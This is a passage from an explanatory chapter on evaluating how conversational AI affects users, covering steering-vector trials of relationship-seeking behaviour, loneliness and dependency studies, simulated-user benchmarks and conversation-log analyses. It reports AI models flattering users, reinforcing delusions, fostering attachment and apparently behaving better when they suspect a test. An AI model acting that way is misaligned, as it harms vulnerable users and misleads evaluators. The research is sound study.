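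Conlon and Schwardmann's trial of economic decisions already has much of this design, including some tasks with a correct answer. Political opinions and family quarrels have no correct answer. For politics, an assessor can ask participants about facts that bear on the opinion, such as what a policy would cost, and check the model's claims as Hackenburg and colleagues did. For a case like Maria's, the assessor could invent a quarrel between sisters, have participants read one sister's account and discuss it with the model, and compare their verdict with that of readers who had seen both accounts.

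Researchers could add another arm that instructs the same model to persuade people on the same questions. This would measure the model's ability to persuade, and comparing the results with those from the arm without such instructions would show how much of that ability it uses unprompted. Researchers could then code the transcripts for tactics and false claims to link any change in belief to what the model said beforehand.

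Such a trial would have to be large. The average condition in the British experiments moved people by 9.4 points, and ordinary conversations will probably move them less. By the 16/*d*² rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a 3-point shift takes about ten times as many people as detecting a 9.4-point shift.

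## Measuring mood and attachment over weeks

A belief can change in nine minutes, but attachment and loneliness develop more slowly. Suppose Maria goes back to the model every evening for a month after the quarrel. Her rating of the first conversation shows how much she enjoyed something new, but not whether she still enjoys the conversations in the fourth week, would miss them, or calls her sister less often.

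Relief during a conversation can also be short-lived. Participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) rated their loneliness before and after a daily chat for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 7.6 points during a chat, but this drop generally shrank over the week. Loneliness also declined by 0.92 points a day, but the chatbot probably didn't cause this, because loneliness declined by 1.42 points a day in the control condition.

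*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work by Croes and Antheunis, who had people talk to a chatbot seven times over three weeks, for five minutes each time. As the weeks passed, the participants felt less drawn to the chatbot and told it less about themselves.

### Setting the dose of one trait

To measure what a trait does to people over a month, a researcher has to hold it at a known strength for that long. Written instructions are unreliable for this, since a user can often talk the model out of them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same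 length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the steering vector and λ for the dose. A positive dose strengthens the trait, a negative dose pushes the model towards the opposite trait, and a dose of zero leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

The trait was relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a social bond, such as claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about oneself or showing personal investment. Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then adjusted the vector *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied *v* to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta,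 at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

In a preliminary study, 297 people judged conversations with the model at different doses of the vector. They found the model steadily more sociable and personal as the dose rose, but not noticeably less coherent. The vector also gave finer control than instructions. Each unit of dose raised an AI judge's rating of relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 points for equivalent instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

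The steered model hardly changed its manner when simulated users asked it to, for example by talking like a close friend. But the researchers ran that check at doses of −1.5 and 1.5, which are stronger than any they used in the trial. The unsteered model changed its manner about as easily as models with written instructions, so the versions at −0.5 and 0.5 may have changed somewhat too.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. People who became attached to the relationship-seeking versions may have been responding partly to flattery.

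### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults for the main trial and randomly assigned about 400 to each of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. A second sample of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

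The main comparison is the average at the two positive doses minus the average at the two negative ones. As in the quarrel trial by Cheng and colleagues, part of any difference may come from the cold versions lowering people's ratings rather than the warm ones raising them.

| Outcome | When measured | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | After each conversation | +7.40 points |
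| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Mood after talking to it | After each conversation | +2.53 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the conversations were over) | Weekly | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by it | Weekly | +10.34 |
| Relying on it | Weekly | +2.71 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | Weekly | +14.48 |
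| Intending to seek AI companionship | Start and end | +5.83 |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | End | +4.93 |
| Emotional health | Start and end | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | Start and end | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The effects changed over time, which the averages don't show. After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19, which narrows the gap by almost 7 points over 19 sessions. The benefit to mood also faded. Companies that train models on ratings of single conversations are therefore likely to overestimate how much people will enjoy this behaviour in the long run.

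Engagement, attachment, perception of the AI as a friend and desire for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues suspect that excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. A trial that compared only the unmodified model with the strongest version could have underestimated the trait's effects at a moderate dose.

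The peak matters because ordinary models are not far from it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. However, the data cover only five doses, so the peak could be well above or below 0.5.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two normally rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, using one weekly statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

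While the relationship-seeking versions were losing their appeal, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the model. Excitement also fades in a healthy friendship as attachment deepens, but one would expect mutual understanding to grow.

The statement about sadness may have meant something different in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good and not just for the weekend. Most of the rise came in that week, and some of the sadness may have been about the end of a paid study that 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed. The 6.04-point difference between the versions is more reliable than the rise, because everyone faced the same ending.

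Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals. For each person, they fitted one line to liking over the month and another to wanting, then classified the person by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because liking fell in 41.1% of people and wanting rose in 68.2%, so about 28% would show this combination if the two were unrelated. The main classification also uses only the direction of each trend line, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply.

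### Number needed to harm

It is more informative to ask whether the relationship-seeking versions made this pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues answer with the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk}_{\text{exposed}} - \text{risk}_{\text{control}}}$$

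The result was 23, a risk difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one. The number was 11, a difference of about 9 points, for people who had a relationship-seeking version and also discussed personal matters, compared with those for whom neither was true.

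The figure of 23 is uncertain. Its p-value of .025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and would be about .05 in the usual two-sided test. The 95% interval for the risk difference would then run from roughly 0 to 9 points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or extremely large. The evidence for the figure of 11 is much stronger (p = .002).

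"Harm" is also a strong word for a combination of two slopes, and nobody diagnosed these people with a dependency. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that the bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies do not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction. An assessor can instead report the measured result, such as "sadder when the conversations end", without a clinical label.

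### Saying goodbye

A question about sadness may lead people to say they feel sad, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 points against 35.9).

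The test only partly supports the questionnaire results. Goodbyes and attachment both peaked at the moderate dose, but on average goodbyes did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them may have been polite. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

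Politeness can't easily explain why goodbyes were more common after a month than after one session. The odds were twice as high, so if 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after a single session. The dose made no detectable difference to goodbyes after one session. One session with a relationship-seeking version also had no detectable effect on beliefs about AI consciousness or on the wish for AI companionship, but the researchers measured those two outcomes a month later, so an immediate effect could have faded.

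### What the missing benefit means

People were no healthier after four weeks with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects, though a few people could still have been severely affected. If 2% of people had deteriorated by one standard deviation and everyone else had stayed the same, the average would have dropped by only 0.02 standard deviations.

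Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long sample with the people who had one session to find out whether talking to any of the versions was better than going without. After a month, those who discussed personal matters had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who discussed policy did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers cautiously suggest that people who have personal conversations with an AI miss out on benefits they could have got from doing something else.

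However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two samples. They recruited both from the same pool and adjusted for people's health at the start, but someone who signs up for 20 sessions may differ from someone who signs up for one in ways that questionnaires don't capture. People in the single-session sample could also use other AI products during the month.

The results may also not fully apply to Maria. Llama 3.1 70B was far smaller than the leading models even when the trial ran in 2025, and a more capable model might hold people's interest longer. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so their attendance doesn't show that they wanted to talk to the model. They also talked to it on a schedule, whereas Maria would open it when she felt upset.

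### Trials of whole products

Earlier in 2025, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI found no such attachment effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the measures, which included an eight-item loneliness scale and a nine-item scale of emotional dependence. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use.

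Neither trial found that a warmer or more engaging version improves people's wellbeing. Their results on attachment differ, possibly because the MIT and OpenAI trial was smaller. With about 327 people for each type of voice or text, it could reliably detect effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or larger. If answers on Kirk and colleagues' 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, their 6.04-point effect on separation distress would be 0.2 standard deviations, which the smaller trial could easily have missed. An engaging voice may also be a weaker treatment than a vector that makes the model claim feelings and personal investment.

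Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. Participants chose how much to use it, so this could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier or that lonelier people use chatbots more.

A much larger French trial did assign participants to use AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The treatment group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and more likely to eat dinner alone. Yet they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group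 did.

These results look worse than Kirk and colleagues', where people who had personal conversations for a month ended up about where the single-session sample was, but the conflict may be small. The French researchers calculated in their advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A decline of that size would be hard to see in Kirk and colleagues' comparison and would matter little to most individuals, though it could matter across millions of users.

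The French trial is also hard to use for judging character. Participants chose their own tools, and the researchers did not see the conversations, so the results can't be traced to any model's behaviour. The instruction to discuss personal matters every day might have encouraged brooding regardless of how the AI replied. A comparison group that wrote about the same matters in a diary would have tested that explanation.

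UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller Canadian trial that did include a writing group. For two weeks, 296 first-year students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

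Researchers can also study the effects of AI use by having people stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (p = .03), and the reduction remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI. Those who took the longer break also spent more time with others in person.

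Most of these people used AI mainly for work, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. An AI can apparently make someone lonelier by being useful, without trying to befriend them. An assessor who finds that a model's users have become lonelier therefore shouldn't assume that the model is relationship-seeking.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing. Its users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations in week 4 and 0.33 in week 6. The contrast with the French trial suggests that the effect of regular conversations with AI depends on what the AI is designed to do.

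### Following companion users for a year

Researchers can't easily assign people to a year of AI companionship, so the longest studies observe people who chose it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use them more for companionship. Heavier users at the follow-up tended to have lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link.

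The estimated indirect effects were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so it is unclear which came first. Someone who has lost touch with friends may feel worse and turn to a chatbot as a result.

The Oxford Internet Institute is running a longer randomised trial, *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, through 2026. It follows people over several months to find out whether prolonged use of AI changes how they see and treat others. For example, if Maria gets used to an AI that never disagrees, she may become less patient with her sister.

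### Choosing scales, timing and length

No single scale covers everything that might change over a month. Between them, Kirk and colleagues and the French team used most of the measures an assessor would need.

| What might change | Example of a measure | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Current feelings, from unpleasant to pleasant | Before and after each conversation |
| Liking | Rating the model from "boring" to "engaging" | After each conversation |
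| Attachment | Sadness at the end of the conversations | Weekly, and after access ends |
| Loneliness and wellbeing | Standard questionnaires such as the UCLA loneliness scale and the WHO-5 | Start, end and a later follow-up |
| Contact with people | Dinners eaten alone in the past week | Start, end and a later follow-up |

The choice of scale can decide the result. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use predicted no significant change on a broader measure of social connection. An assessor who picks the scale after seeing the data can therefore get either answer. Fréget and colleagues avoided this by naming their outcomes in advance, and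 planned to correct for the number of outcomes tested.

Asking repeatedly makes it possible to separate the size of an effect from its growth. A simplified version of Kirk and colleagues' model for person *i* at time *t* is:

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda_i + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \lambda_i t + u_i + w_i t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of the dose at the start, and β₃ is how much that effect changes with each session or week. The terms *u* and *w* let each person have their own starting level and trend. For engagement, β₁ was positive and β₃ was negative. A study with one session can't estimate β₃. If people are asked too often, such as every Friday, how sad they are about a chatbot, they may start to think of it as something to be sad about.

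Four weeks is a sensible minimum, but it may not be enough. The engagement advantage was still shrinking when the trial ended, so we don't know where it would have settled. At the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. The Flourish results were also still improving between weeks 4 and 6. A follow-up some weeks after the last conversation would show whether people miss the model once the payments have stopped.

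Previous use of AI companions can affect the results of even a long trial. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used companions talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the new chatbot began to converge on their view of their own companion. Among such users, differences between two test models may shrink because each person is partly rating their own companion. An assessor should record earlier use and analyse newcomers separately.

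### Dropout and vulnerable participants

People who dislike a model or feel worse for using it are likely to leave the study early, so those who remain will make the model look better than it is. Kirk and colleagues kept 91.2% of the people who had at least one conversation, and dropout did not differ between versions. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their original sample. They corrected statistically for who came back, but the correction depends on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data.

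An assessor should first compare everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the model as often as asked. Comparing only those who did would bring back the problem of self-chosen use. If more people drop out of one group than the other, a method called Lee bounds, which Fréget and colleagues included in their plan, gives a range for the effect. Suppose 90% of the control group return for the final survey but only 80% of the treatment group. The assessor removes the happiest 11% of the returning control group, so that both groups keep the same share of their original members, and calculates the effect. The assessor then puts those people back, removes the unhappiest 11% and recalculates the effect. If both results show harm, the difference in dropout can't easily explain the harm.

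Effects on the people at greatest risk are harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, which includes few people in crisis, so we can learn little about such people from the study's averages. The study also took precautions. Participants could end any conversation with a button for reporting harm, which they used only for technical problems. They also received weekly debriefings and, at the end of the study, information about relationships with AI.

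Recruiting isolated or depressed people would give better evidence, but it would expose them to the harm the assessor suspects. If a trial includes them, a clinician should monitor their scores during the month, with a rule set in advance for when someone has to stop. It would also be reasonable to exclude them until the model has passed tests with simulated users.

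## Using simulated users and conversation logs

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it with simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. After release, the developer can study logs of real conversations. Both methods are much cheaper than a month-long trial with 2,000 people, and neither exposes anyone to a model they wouldn't otherwise have used. But simulated users have no real relationships to neglect, and logs contain only what people typed.

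### How a test with simulated users works

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) present AnthroBench, a test of how often a model behaves as if it were a person. They took 14 behaviours from earlier research and sorted them into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as showing empathy or validating the user's feelings.

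They first wrote 120 questions likely to bring out these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model then adapted each question to eight scenarios, two each in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This produced 960 opening messages. In one, a burnt-out user remembers how much easier childhood felt and asks what the model enjoyed most as a kid.

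Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the user, following instructions that described the scenario and how to write. Each conversation ran for five turns, and each tested model wrote 4,800 replies in total. Three judge models from different companies labelled the replies. For each of 13 behaviours, each judge assessed every reply three times, and its most frequent answer was used. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. That took 13 × 4,800 × 3 × 3 = 561,600 judgements per tested model. The remaining behaviour was the use of first-person pronouns, which a program counted. The judges agreed with human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with one another.

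The four tested models, all from 2024, had similar profiles. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most humanlike behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would have missed those appearances.

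Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to show humanlike behaviour if the previous reply had. They suggest that such behaviour may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation, but some conversations may be of a kind that prompts it throughout.

The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see these behaviours, because Ibrahim and colleagues designed every opening message to elicit them. The test is better suited to comparing models, since each one is tested with the same opening messages and the same simulated user.

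### Checking the labels against people

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether the behaviours they had counted affect how people see a model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro two sets of instructions, one for frequent humanlike behaviour and one for very little, and randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, the first version scored 4 on average and the second 3.25. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one from the first group would give the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. When people described the chatbot in their own words, the first group also used language closer to how one would describe a person.

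AnthroBench is better validated than most automated tests, but only as a predictor of how people perceive a model's personality. Nobody measured whether the more humanlike version changed what people believed, how they felt the following week or how often they saw their friends. Those effects don't always follow from how people see a model. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking made people see the AI as more of a friend but didn't change their emotional health. A developer could therefore use AnthroBench to predict how human a model will seem to Maria, but not whether she will call her sister less often because of it.

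The check also compared two extreme versions of one model. It doesn't show whether users would notice the much smaller differences between two commercial models, or which of the 14 behaviours made the difference.

### Reading a conversation and having one

Another way to involve people cheaply is to have them read simulated conversations. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most, the chatbot had instructions to show one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user, claiming to have emotions or implying a romance ("my darling"). Control conversations had no such instruction. First 628 Americans rated the chatbots, then 3,646 people in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria did.

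Companionship behaviours made the chatbots slightly less likeable and less trusted in both studies. In the larger study, these behaviours also made the chatbots seem less humanlike, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user did especially badly.

Those results conflict with the studies in which people talked to the model themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants found the version with more of these behaviours more humanlike, and Kirk and colleagues' participants found relationship-seeking versions more likeable. This may be partly because CompanionSim tested one behaviour at a time, including some that most people would dislike. An automated judge also found validation in 57% of the control conversations that weren't supposed to feature it, which would make any effect of validation look smaller.

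But Anthis and colleagues also point out that their raters were third parties. A rater may find "my darling" insincere or alarming when the person receiving it finds it comforting. If strangers read Maria's conversation and disliked the model's flattery, we would still know little about whether it worked on her.

### Whether simulated users react as people do

Researchers usually check a simulated user by asking whether it seems realistic. For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had five experts rate six candidate models across ten scenarios without knowing which was which, and chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulator. They used it for every model they tested to keep the comparison fair.

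Language models can easily seem realistic. Raters gave AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for humanlikeness, and CompanionSim's raters found the simulated chatbots more natural than the chatbots in real conversations. But a test of character needs a simulated user that reacts to flattery or pressure as a person would, and *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that writing like a person doesn't ensure this. Giving simulators samples of real users' messages to imitate made the wording more similar for 11 of 12 models, but on each measure of how closely the simulators matched users' feedback to the AI, only three of ten models improved.

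Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between simulated users and people in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, running the same scenarios with both. In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, it played a salesperson who knew that a product didn't suit the customer. The researchers varied five of the AI's traits, including warmth and transparency (whether it sometimes showed the user its private reasoning). They ran 2,000 simulations, with GPT-4o playing both the user and the AI, and recruited 290 people.

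In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality mattered most and the AI's traits had little influence, but with real people the AI's traits mattered most, and transparency had the strongest effects. In the sales scenario, transparency lowered an AI judge's ratings of truthfulness and of how much the customer learned when the customer was simulated. It raised both ratings when the customer was a real person, though the real customers themselves thought the transparent salesperson was less truthful, perhaps because they could see its motives. The simulations and the human study agreed fairly well in one scenario, about travel restrictions during a health scare.

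A developer who relied on the simulated negotiations would have concluded that the AI's character hardly matters, a serious error in a test of character. Still, the human half of the study provides limited evidence. Its 290 participants were spread over 25 combinations of scenario and AI traits, about 12 to each, and the statistical method gives no significance tests for individual effects. Only 25 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that trait. The simulations, by contrast, assigned high and low agreeableness equally often, and a model told to play a disagreeable person will probably exaggerate. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but at two to three times their size in people.

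The simulated user can also change how the tested model behaves, as it did with Gemini in Google DeepMind's manipulation study. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so their good behavior in a staged conversation is weaker evidence of how they would treat Maria.

### Testing models on messages that people really sent

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using messages from real conversations. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. From 1.4 million English messages, they selected 322 opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break at least one of their rules for healthy social behaviour. The rules forbid, for example, unsolicited flattery, invented personal experiences and offering the AI as a replacement for human company. Language models then rewrote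 other messages from the collection to make violations more likely, which added 647 messages.

Huang and colleagues gave these 969 messages to 26 models, and an AI judge checked the replies for 3,147 possible violations. Grok 3 had the highest violation rate, 67.3%. Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest, 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 28.6%. In the one case the researchers tested, giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

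These rates are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often users encounter the behaviour. The list includes only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so every case in the test is difficult.

The rewritten messages also show that looking human is weak evidence that a message is real. When seven annotators saw a real message next to a rewritten one that had passed an automated filter for naturalness, they identified the real one only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

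The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, which they keep unpublished so that developers can't train on them. At each turn, the model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, but the ranking changed somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from sixth to 14th, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often in these conversations.

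This design has a drawback that simulated users don't have. The person in the log was answering ChatGPT, so their next message is the same whatever the tested model writes. If ChatGPT told someone that their sister was being selfish and the tested model would have asked for the sister's side, the next message in the log is still a reply to ChatGPT's criticism. EUDAIMONIA can therefore measure a model's responses to real people, but not their reactions to those responses. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as a demonstrated harm.

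### Delusions over many turns

The influence of user and model on each other matters most when beliefs escalate, as when a chatbot encourages someone who thinks they have uncovered a conspiracy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models an extreme version of this mathematically. It replaces the human with an ideal reasoner, who starts undecided between a true and a false claim and updates correctly on everything the chatbot reports. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. The reasoner almost never became convinced of the false claim with an impartial chatbot. This happened more often with a sycophantic one, even though the reasoner made no mistakes in logic and was wrong only about how far to trust the chatbot. The result shows that a delusional spiral doesn't require gullibility, but it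 doesn't measure how often real people fall into one.

Most tests of how chatbots handle delusions use invented conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews six earlier tests and notes that none used data from real users. One of the most careful, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), used a language model called Kimi K2 to play a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion, pushing back and suggesting outside help.

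GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested getting help about equally often in ChatGPT, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent towards the end of the conversation. A user whose delusion is deepening needs help more at turn 20 than at turn 4, so two models with the same average rate could differ greatly in how well they protect that person.

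One conversation also shows the limits of the simulated user. GPT-5 repeatedly urged the user to get help. The user then reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while continuing to chat, and GPT-5 responded as if nothing were odd.

Real conversations suggest that users and chatbots influence each other. In the chat logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. The researchers compared a statistical model in which influence runs both ways with one in which only users influence chatbots. The first fitted the data far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 2,990, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. But a common cause could also explain this, such as an illness that worsens during the conversation and affects everything the user types. The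 sample also consists of people with delusions, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how ChatGPT or any other chatbot treats the average user.

### The programming interface and the product

Kirgis and colleagues designed their study mainly to compare two ways of reaching a model. Researchers normally use a programming interface (API), which lets their software send messages and collect replies automatically. Ordinary users open a website or app, where the company may add standing instructions, safety filters or a system that passes sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI offered API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that were supposed to match the models in ChatGPT. To test whether they did, the research assistants ran half of the conversations by copying each message into ChatGPT by hand.

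GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. An assessor therefore can't correct API results by assuming the chat product is always safer. With only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, the exact ratios are uncertain.

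Results can also go out of date quickly. A test of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same scenarios in October, they found roughly the reverse ratio, although the model's name had not changed. A result about a model's character should state the date and interface of the test, and an assessor who wants to know how Maria's model treats her should test the app she uses.

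### What the logs of 1.5 million conversations contain

Conversation logs avoid this problem because they come from the product itself. The largest study that uses them to examine effects on users' beliefs and decisions is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

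A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The table shows how often conversations were rated severe on each scale, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe rate |
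|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,150 conversations in the sample. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it would mean about 76,000 daily. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

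Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations involved severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis; 1 in 1,200 involved strong attachment to Claude; 1 in 2,500 involved dependence on it for daily life; and 1 in 3,900 involved treating it as a supreme authority. Conversations rated higher on any of these factors generally had more potential for disempowerment.

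The rates of severe cases are rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate distortion of beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, so if the classifier wrongly rated 5% of those as severe, they would make up more than a quarter of the severe cases. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

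### Why "potential" is not an effect

Sharma and colleagues measured what they call disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. The patient could easily come to harm, but whether they do depends on how the doctor behaves.

Suppose Claude tells Maria that her sister is manipulative, without asking for details. Opus 4.5 could rate the conversation as having the potential to distort Maria's value judgements. But Maria might ignore the remark, or might have held that opinion for years. Her sister might also actually be manipulative, which no classifier can determine from Maria's messages.

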